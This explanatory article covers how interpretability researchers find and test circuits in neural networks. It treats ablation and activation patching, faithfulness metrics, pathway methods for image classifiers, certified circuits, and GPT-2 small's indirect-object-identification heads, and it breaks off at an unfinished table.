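# Locating the circuits in neural networks that carry particular predictions or failures

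## What a circuit is and how researchers test one

A neural network uses millions or billions of numerical weights to turn an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output. Training sets those weights from examples, and nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those steps, and much of it concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour, such as recognising cars or getting a certain kind of sum wrong. The term comes from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), an essay on the inner workings of an image classifier.

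Calling a set of a network's parts a circuit means claiming that those parts cause a particular behaviour. If the claim is right, the network should still show the behaviour when researchers disable everything else, and lose it when they disable only those parts. Testing this is difficult because researchers can disable parts in several ways that give different results, and because they must also decide what counts as a part.

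### A network drawn as a graph

Researchers first represent the network's computation as a graph. Each node is a part of the network that computes something, and each edge carries one part's output to another part's input.

In a convolutional image classifier such as InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues studied, a circuit diagram closely follows the weights. Each layer contains many channels, each of which slides small grids of weights across the previous layer's output and gives high values wherever one visual pattern appears. The channels are the diagram's nodes, and the edge between two channels in neighbouring layers is a grid of weights, five by five in one example from Olah and colleagues. If a weight is positive, activity in the earlier channel at that spot raises the later channel's activity, and if it is negative, lowers it. InceptionV1 has a car detector whose weights raise its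 activity for windows at the top of the patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. The window detector, the wheel detector, the car detector and the two edges that connect the first two to the third form a small circuit.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, take more unpacking. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, several to a layer and independent of one another, which move information from some positions to others. Then comes an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately through a layer of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the change at layer $i$ as

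$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

The stream is only a running sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each part takes in the outputs of all the parts before it, so an edge runs from each part to every later one, including parts many layers further on. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve heads, has 11,611 such edges, or 32,491 if each head's three inputs are counted separately. Each edge is one term in a sum, not a stored grid of weights, and a researcher can replace that term while leaving the others alone.

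### How finely to cut

Nodes can be larger or smaller than heads and channels. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, from whole layers through single heads and single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Large parts are easy to search because there are few of them. GPT-2 small, for example, has only twelve layers. But a whole layer contributes to almost everything the model does, so locating a behaviour there explains little. Searching over neurons takes much more computation, because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Single neurons may also not be meaningful units. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

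Researchers try to get around this by using learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that they train to rewrite a model's activations (the values its parts take on a given input) as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary of learned directions. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, and each resulting feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The part of the activations that the sum fails to reconstruct is the error term. It accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

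A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the values it is given. The transcoder makes its prediction through a much wider layer in which few units are active at once, so researchers can follow a circuit through the MLP layer feature by feature, as Dunefsky (2024) did in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units each. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the company Anthropic, replaces a model's MLP layers with one to get a "replacement model" that is easier to trace. Such a substitute can match the original's behaviour through different computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this fault in a toy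 model with a known answer.

It is now less clear whether circuits made of features are smaller than circuits made of neurons. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches verbs to their subjects. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues attributed much of this gap to where earlier work had measured the neurons. An MLP layer ends by multiplying its neurons' values by a matrix, and earlier work had used the output of that multiplication. Using the values from just before it made circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's importance as well, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on the same kind of task in Llama 3.1 8B, a model over a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M.

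That is a strong result for plain neurons, at least on grammar. Neurons also need no auxiliary network and leave no error term. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise found autoencoder features no better than neurons for finding where a model represents a given concept. However, crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated features easier to interpret than neurons.

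### Four ways to ablate a part

Researchers ablate part of a network by replacing its output to see what depends on it. Suppose a neuron's value ranges from 4 to 6 across a task's inputs, averages 5, and is 6 on the current input. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, mean ablation sets it to 5, and resample ablation sets it to the neuron's value on another input, such as 4. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, sets it to the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to what they were before. No formula gives that constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks.

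Setting the neuron to 0 is a poor way to simulate its absence here, because the neuron never takes that value in normal use and later parts weren't trained to handle it. Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the part conveyed about the input, and only this loss indicates how much the part matters. Spoofing is the false or incoherent information that the replacement introduces.

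In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zeroing. The optimal constant also conveys nothing about the particular input, so the extra damage from the other methods must be spoofing. On this task, then, the replacement value accounted for at least two thirds of the typical component's importance as measured by the older methods.

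Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people, the ablated part still conveys that the text is English and concerns two people. Researchers often want this because it keeps general grammar out of the circuit, but the circuit then accounts only for the differences between those prompts.

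Researchers also choose whether to ablate a node, which changes what every later part of the network receives from it, or an edge, which changes what only one later part receives. Miller and colleagues list six such choices and found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices. The scores were highly sensitive to these differences, so a circuit's score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

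### Activation patching, step by step

Resample ablation becomes a more precise tool, activation patching, when the researcher picks the other input deliberately. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with a model that completes the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". For the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", the model prefers "Paris". Here is one version of the procedure, with invented numbers.

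1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every part. Record the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Say it is 4.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same quantity, still "Rome" minus "Paris". Say it is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part's output, for example that of the fifth MLP layer at the landmark's name, with the output saved in step 1. Let everything after it compute as usual. Say the logit difference is now 0.5.
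4. Divide the recovered amount by the whole gap: (0.5 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 0.5. The patch has restored half of the preference for "Rome".
5. Repeat for every other part and position of interest.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the fraction in step 4 as its measure.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model patching can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre leaves the language and the question unchanged, so patching can only find parts that handle the landmark and what the model recalls about it. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find the parts that detect the prompt's language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would show where the model selects which fact to recall.

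Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the part. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two parts. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising either part breaks the completion. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because the corrupted prompt still lacks the word "Peace". Denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation already includes the head's effect.

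### Faithfulness, necessity and minimality

Patching usually tries parts one at a time. Once a search, by hand or by an automated method, has proposed a circuit, researchers have to test its parts together, and the standard score is faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, most often as the average logit difference. The researcher calculates it for the full model, for the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and for the empty circuit, in which every part is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 2.7. Then F = (2.7 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.5 / 2.8, or 0.89. An F of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated, and an F of 1 means it matches the full model's average. Subtracting the empty circuit's score matters because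 a model with every part set to its mean value may still favour one answer. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a corrupted input to set the baseline. They hold every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value and compare how much the circuit and the full model each change when the input changes from corrupted to clean.

F can exceed 1. If the circuit had scored 3.3, F would be 1.11, which happens when a circuit leaves out parts that push against the right answer. Whether this is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues observe in *MIB* that researchers use the same word for two purposes, finding the parts that help a model perform and finding the parts that explain what it does, and they propose a separate score for each. An F of 1.11 is better than 1 for the first purpose but counts as an error of 0.11 for the second, which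 is the relevant one for studying a model's failures.

Averaging over prompts can also hide disagreement between the circuit and the model. If the model scores 5 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 1 and 5, F is 1 even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the model's and is 0 only when they are identical.

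To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researcher instead ablates it, keeps the rest of the network and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. If the remainder scores 0.6 in the example above, it retains (0.6 − 0.2) / 2.8, or 0.14, of the behaviour, so the network has lost 0.86 of it. Marks et al. and Arora et al. report the retained share as "completeness", for which the ideal value is 0.

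The entire network passes both tests perfectly, so researchers also need to consider a circuit's size. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is necessary. Researchers often report only the share of the network's edges that the circuit contains, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the literature makes no claim to have found the smallest circuit. As a control, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. *MIB* scores search methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, which prevents researchers from reporting only the size at which their method does best.

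### Redundant parts

If a network outputs the larger of the values carried by two routes, A and B, and both values are 3, zero ablation works well enough.

| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

When either of two routes, A and B, can produce the full output alone, a researcher who ablates one at a time finds no effect and concludes that neither matters, although together they are the whole mechanism. Route A alone has a faithfulness of 1 because it produces the full output without B, but its necessity is 0 because B produces the full output without A. The same holds for B, so only a circuit containing both routes scores 1 on both faithfulness and necessity.

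Minimality needs a more careful definition here, because the simple one would allow either route to be removed. The 2022 study that mapped GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit introduced one, which Yao and Prakash (2024) explain in the course notes *Circuit Discovery*. A part belongs in the circuit if removing it changes the output once some group of other circuit parts has been removed. Once B is removed, removing A as well lowers the output from 3 to 0, so A stays in. The number of possible groups doubles with each added part, so large circuits can't be checked without sampling.

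Patching in both directions also helps, because one direction can reveal routes that the other misses. For example, if the output is the larger of the values on two routes, and both values are 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising either route alone leaves the output at 3, so noising reveals neither. Denoising either one raises the output from 0 to 3, so denoising reveals both. If the output is instead the smaller of the two values, noising reveals both routes, while denoising them one at a time reveals neither.

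In GPT-2 small, when researchers ablate certain attention heads, backup heads that had contributed little until then take over the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost performance. Ablating one head at a time therefore tends to understate its importance, though the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice.

### Two meanings of "the circuit for a failure"

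Researchers use the word "circuit" for two different things when the behaviour they are studying is a mistake. Suppose a model answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8, and three parts are involved. Part C passes the two numbers to parts A and B. Part A then raises the logit for 56 by 2, and part B raises the logit for 54 by 3.

A task circuit preserves a behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that such a circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, because it is meant to explain the model rather than how to multiply. In the multiplication example, the correct answer is 56 but the model outputs 54. Parts A, B and C together also output 54, while A and C alone output 56. A circuit without B explains the model less well because it omits the part that decided the outcome. Zhang and colleagues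 therefore measure exact error agreement, the share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. Faithfulness cannot replace this measure, because dropping B raises the average score for the right answer, so a circuit without B may look excellent.

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "error circuit" for a set of parts whose removal corrects the model's mistakes while leaving its correct answers largely intact. In the example, the error circuit is B alone, since the model answers 56 when B is removed. B is not a task circuit, because without C it has no numbers to work on and produces nothing. Nor is the three-part task circuit an error circuit, since removing it leaves the model with no answer to 7 × 8.

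Liu and colleagues test an error circuit on two sets of questions: those the model got wrong, where accuracy should rise, and those it got right, where accuracy should hold. The second set matters as much as the first, because an ablation that raised every answer by 2 would also change 54 to 56, but it would make the correct answers wrong. Passing both tests still doesn't establish the mechanism. B beats A by only one point here, so an ablation that weakened B's input from C could change the answer to 56 without changing the part that computes the wrong answer.

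## The pathways an image classifier uses for one class

In 2018, two years before *Zoom In*, Wang, Su and colleagues proposed distillation guided routing in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. The method automatically searches an image classifier for the channels behind its decision, one image at a time. Researchers called these channels a pathway or a critical path, which means the same as a circuit.

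### A gate on every channel

The method gives each channel a gate, a number λ that multiplies the channel's output. A gate of 1 leaves the channel as it was and a gate of 0 switches it off. For an image $x$, Wang and colleagues look for the set of gates Λ that minimises

$$L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from the full network and $f(x;\Lambda)$ is the list from the gated one. The first term is smallest when the two lists agree. The second term, with γ set to 0.05, penalizes open gates and pushes each gate towards 0 unless the prediction depends on its channel. Gates can't be negative, because a negative gate would flip the sign of a channel's output and feed later layers values they never receive in normal use.

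All gates start at 1. Wang and colleagues then run thirty steps of gradient descent on the gates, with the network's weights fixed, and keep the set of gate values with the lowest loss among those that preserved the network's top answer. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it works on mistakes, such as classifying a cat as a dog, as well as on correct answers.

In VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, the pathways contained 13.5 per cent of the channels on average. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues report 12.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 22.4 per cent for AlexNet, two other classifiers. When they instead removed VGG-16's least active channels, a few at a time, until the top answer changed, 89 per cent of the channels remained. The search for pathways discards any gates that change the answer, so the pathways' exact match with the full network's accuracy is not evidence for them.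 Removing the pathway from the full network is a better test. Zeroing the 1 per cent of pathway channels with the largest gates, about one channel in 800 overall, lowered accuracy by 34 per cent. Zeroing the whole pathway lowered it to nearly zero.

Wang and colleagues then compared pathways across 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The gates alone sorted the photographs by class better in higher layers. Within a class, pathways also varied with the scene. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group of similar pathways came from side views of the fish and another from pictures of squatting anglers holding one.

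They also studied adversarial images, which are changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. They altered a picture of a tabby cat until the network answered "car wheel". The altered picture's pathway stayed close to the original's in the early layers, but in the later layers it came to resemble the pathways of real car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat", the pathways of the two classes overlapped too much to show a clear shift.

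This difference was large enough to use for detecting altered images. A classifier given only the gates, trained on one photograph per class and an altered copy of each, reached an AUC of 0.905. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random real image above a random altered one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC with AlexNet's gates was only 0.78. The altered images used for training and testing came from the same kind of attack, so these scores are weak evidence of how well detection would work against an attacker who knows about the detector.

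In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, published later in 2018, Yu, Qin and Chen looked for one path per class instead of one per image. They used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They kept every channel in the early layers, which detect colours and edges that all classes share. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they scored each channel by multiplying its average activity on the class by the sensitivity of the class's score to that channel. They then kept the top 10 per cent of channels, or 52 of 512.

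Without retraining, the cut-down networks accepted 98.6 per cent of the images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0 per cent of the others. If all ten classes are equally common, about half of the images such a network accepts belong to another class. The paths had kept what the network needs to recognise a class but had lost some of what it needs to reject images of other classes.

### Neurons that pruning revives

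Wang and colleagues used a loss that rewards a small pathway that gives the same answer as the full network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that a pathway can meet this goal with neurons that did not contribute to the original answer.

In the networks studied, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 0 if the sum is negative, so many neurons are inactive on any given image. Suppose the score for a class is half of neuron A's value plus all of neuron N's, and N's value is B minus A, or 0 if that is negative. If A is 2 and B is 1 on some image, N is 0 and the score is 1, all of it from A. If a pruning method removes A, N rises to 1 and the score is still 1. The remaining pathway, from B through N, gives the right score even though N was inactive on this image in the original network.

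Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to find out how far this can go. At each step it removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the score, so inactive neurons stay in and some of them become active. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10 per cent of the neurons remained. About 69 per cent of those had been inactive on the original image.

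The figure for distillation guided routing was about 8 per cent. The results depended heavily on the gates' starting value, which Wang and colleagues had set to 1 without discussing the choice. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways drifted much further from the neurons that had been active.

So the objection applies more strongly to the goal than to the pathways Wang and colleagues published. Further tests by Khakzar and colleagues support this. They restricted the network to a single pathway for a photograph of figs and generated the image that activated it most strongly. Most pathways found by pruning produced images resembling noise, but the one found by the original routing method, with gates starting at 1, did not.

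### Ranking neurons by what they contribute

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by their contribution to the score on the unaltered network. The simpler of their two measures estimates how much the score Φ would change if a neuron's value $a$ were 0:

$$c = \left| a \, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a} \right|$$

This is a Taylor approximation. It multiplies the neuron's value by the slope of the score at that value, which can give a badly wrong estimate if the slope changes between that value and 0. Suppose the score rises by 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and $a$ is now 3. The slope at 3 is 0, so the estimated contribution is 0, although removing the neuron would lower the score by 1.

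Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope over the whole route from 0 to the actual value:

$$c = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a)}{\partial a} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the route and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps, then rank all the neurons in the network together and keep the top few. Both measures multiply by $a$, so a neuron that was inactive on the image always scores 0, and a revived neuron can't be selected.

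The researchers tested the resulting pathways indirectly, by tracing them back to pixels. They deleted the pixels that a pathway marked as most important, retrained the network on the damaged pictures and measured its accuracy. On a set of bird photographs, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.099 for the pathways and 0.242 for integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels. Grad-CAM, an established way of making heat maps, did about as well as the pathways, at 0.096. The pathways therefore do depend on the parts of the picture that matter, but this test can't establish that they are the network's whole mechanism for the class.

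Giving inactive neurons no credit is also a choice, because it treats an activation of 0 as the absence of information. If a neuron responds to stripes, its inactivity on a picture of a horse may be part of the reason the network doesn't answer "zebra". Mean ablation would set the neuron to its average activation and might reveal this.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for circuits, defined as sets of edges, in vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers cut the object out of a photograph, fill the hole with plausible background and run the network on both versions. Edges in the circuit keep their values from the original photograph, while all other edges instead take their values from the version without the object. The researchers test the edges one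 by one and drop each one whose removal barely lowers the class's lead over its competitors.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit for a whole class depends on the example images as well as on the network. If half of the crocodile photographs show birds in the background, a search may include a channel that responds to birds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find parts that don't depend on a few particular examples, and it works with any existing search method.

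1. Collect example images of the class. Anani and colleagues use 50 per class.
2. Delete each image at random with probability $p_{del}$. At 0.6, about 20 of the 50 remain.
3. Run the search method on what remains. In the main experiments, this method scores each channel's relevance to the class and keeps the top share in each layer.
4. Repeat the deletion and the search 1,000 times and count how often each part was selected.
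5. Certify a part as "in" if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the share of votes against it is. Abstain on every other part.
6. Build the circuit from the parts certified as in. Parts with split votes stay out.

The threshold and the deletion rate together determine a radius $r$, the number of example images that someone could add, remove or replace without overturning a certified decision:

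$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and $p_{del}$ = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so $r$ is 5. Changing five images can only affect a rerun in which at least one of them survives deletion. All five disappear in 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the reruns, so the change can shift at most 41 per cent of the votes. A part that had more than 95 per cent would keep more than 54 per cent, still a majority. With six changed images, its share could fall to 48 per cent.

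Anani and colleagues describe the result as a circuit that provably stays unchanged, but their proof supports a weaker claim. It guarantees that a certified part's share of the reruns stays on the same side of 50 per cent, but not that it stays above τ. Suppose $p_{del}$ = 0.6, for which $r$ is 1, and every rerun selected a particular part. If one photograph is replaced with another that always keeps that part out of the top group when present, the part's share falls to 60 per cent, because the new photograph is present in 40 per cent of the reruns. The part still has a majority, but the procedure would now abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit.

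A larger radius also needs more images. Deleting 90 per cent of 50 photographs leaves about five, which is too few for the search method to work well, so the main image results use a radius of 1. With 1,000 photographs per class, Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59 and still did better than the ordinary method.

Circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101 were tested on ImageNet and on four shifted image sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fool classifiers. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses, backgrounds and weather, and covers only six of the classes. The ImageNet-C pictures are blurred, and ImageNet-O shows objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Each accuracy below is the highest that a circuit of any size achieved, and the number in brackets is that circuit's share of the channels.

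| Image set | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and score higher in every row. Abstaining seems to matter, because a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 reruns did clearly worse. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to dials and watch faces, whereas many channels with split votes responded to hands and wrists. But the size of the gain depends on the network and the search method. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points. In ResNet-101, scoring channels by activity instead of relevance produced a certified circuit that reached only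 36 per cent on ImageNet-A.

The accuracies are hard to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent. None of ImageNet's labels is correct for the pictures in ImageNet-O, so a circuit can score 98 per cent there only by giving the class's name to things that don't belong to the class. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuit 94 per cent. The circuit may be a good crocodile detector, but it doesn't match what the network does with most of those photographs.

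The GPT-2 small results avoid part of this problem, since the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. Here the circuits are made up of edges, which the search method scores with integrated gradients. On the name-completion task, certified circuits needed 12.9 per cent of the edges for perfect accuracy and ordinary ones needed 30 per cent. On a harder version with longer prompts, certified circuits needed 12.5 per cent and ordinary ones 20 per cent. On a task about years, in which "1799 to the year" should lead to 1800 and not 1840, certified circuits needed 1 per cent and ordinary ones 4 per cent. When Anani and colleagues added distracting text to the harder name prompts, the certified circuit scored 91 per cent, the ordinary one 85 per cent and the full model 79 per cent.

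The radii for these language circuits ranged from 8 to 59. At a radius of 59, the procedure deletes 99 per cent of the 100 prompts, leaving one on average.

Even a large radius doesn't prove that a circuit is right. The guarantee covers how the search method's output depends on the examples, not whether that output describes the network correctly. A search method that ignored the images and always returned the same 500 channels would pass with unanimous votes. Similarly, if nearly every crocodile photograph shows water, the search will select a water channel in nearly every rerun, and replacing a handful of photographs won't remove it. Stability is good evidence that a circuit isn't an accident of sampling, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the search method or one that all the examples share.

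### Pruned networks don't have smaller class circuits

Simplifying the network first might also produce smaller circuits. Pruning removes most of a trained network's weights, and a short period of further training then recovers much of the lost accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this process makes a vision transformer's decisions simpler, mainly using DeiT-III.

The weights became more modular as more of them were removed, forming clearer groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Zhang compared the network's modularity with that of copies whose weights had been shuffled. The gap was 0.27 for the original network, 0.54 after removing 70 per cent of the weights and 1.03 after removing 90 per cent. Most of the increase at 70 per cent came from which weights were removed, since the gap was only 0.33 against shuffled copies with the same weights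 missing.

Zhang then extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes by learning a mask over 74,160 nodes and mean-ablating those outside the circuit. Several precautions made the comparison fair. Like Wang and colleagues, Zhang trained each circuit to match the network's decisions instead of the labels. Half the test images were from the class and half from others, so a circuit couldn't do well by always predicting the class. Transformers rescale their activations at every layer, and when most nodes are ablated, the rescaling amplifies the few that remain, so Zhang capped it at the level in the full network. Zhang also trimmed the circuits so that, for each class, every network's circuit matched that network equally well.

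| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average circuit, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.6–15.8% | 15.8–15.9% |
| Nodes in at least 90% of class circuits | 2.66% | 2.82–2.90% | 3.11% |

The circuits were slightly larger after pruning, and different classes shared at least as many nodes as before. Further training without pruning enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70 per cent added another 0.58. The pruned circuits had about three to nine times fewer weights than the original's, but pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits held at least as large a share of those that remained. Language models trained with sparse weights from the start have much smaller circuits, so the result applies to pruning after training and not to sparsity in general. Zhang tested only two closely related vision transformers,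 and the exact sizes depend on the extraction method. With resample ablation instead of mean ablation, the difference at 90 per cent pruning was no longer clear.

Zhang also used the damage from pruning to test the original network's circuits independently. If a circuit holds what a class depends on, restoring its weights should repair the network's performance on that class. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the weights with no further training, then restored only those inside one class's circuit, a few per cent of the total. This undid 93 per cent of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the correct class and summed over the 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or among randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42 per cent. Accuracy on the American alligator, the worst-hit class, had fallen from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the weights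 in its circuit brought it back to 92.

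## How GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence

Anani and colleagues tested their certified circuits on indirect object identification (IOI), a name-completion task that is one of the most studied in this field. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and traced by hand the attention heads that carry it out.

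Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice and output the one left over. The researchers concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out most of this procedure.

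### Path patching

When a researcher patches one head's output in the ordinary way, every later head recomputes its output from the changed input. The measured effect therefore combines what the head adds directly to the logits with what it does through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. It requires the original prompt and a new one that has the same grammar but three unrelated names and no repeated name, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to".

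Suppose the researcher wants to know how much one head, the sender, affects a particular input of a later head, the receiver.

1. Run the new prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again. Set the sender to its output from the new prompt and hold every other head at its output from the original one, while the MLP layers recompute. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
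4. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after it compute as usual and measure the logit difference.

Because step 3 keeps the other heads' outputs fixed, the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. A large fall in the logit difference means the model relies on this route. When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the prediction. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that later researchers extended the method to any number of paths at once.

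### The 26 heads

Each attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, and the closer the match, the more attention that position gets. The head then copies values from those positions in proportion to the attention. Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching the direct route to the logits from three heads called name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply lowered the logit difference. At the final "to", these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head, so the name movers copy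 whatever name they attend to.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". Path patching into their queries pointed to four heads, which Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, "John". At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the first "John".

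The S-inhibition heads' output could carry the name "John", its position, or both. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing that output with the heads' output from altered sentences. When "Mary" and "John" had swapped places in the opening clause, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" on average got the higher logit. When the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore signal which name to avoid mainly by its position, and to a lesser extent by the name itself.

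The pointer comes from two groups of heads, both active at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the word after it. They rely on previous-token heads, which record at "went" that the word before was "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences: after A, B and then A again, they attend to B and raise its logit. In the IOI circuit they instead provide a position, which is all the S-inhibition heads use.

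| Group | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
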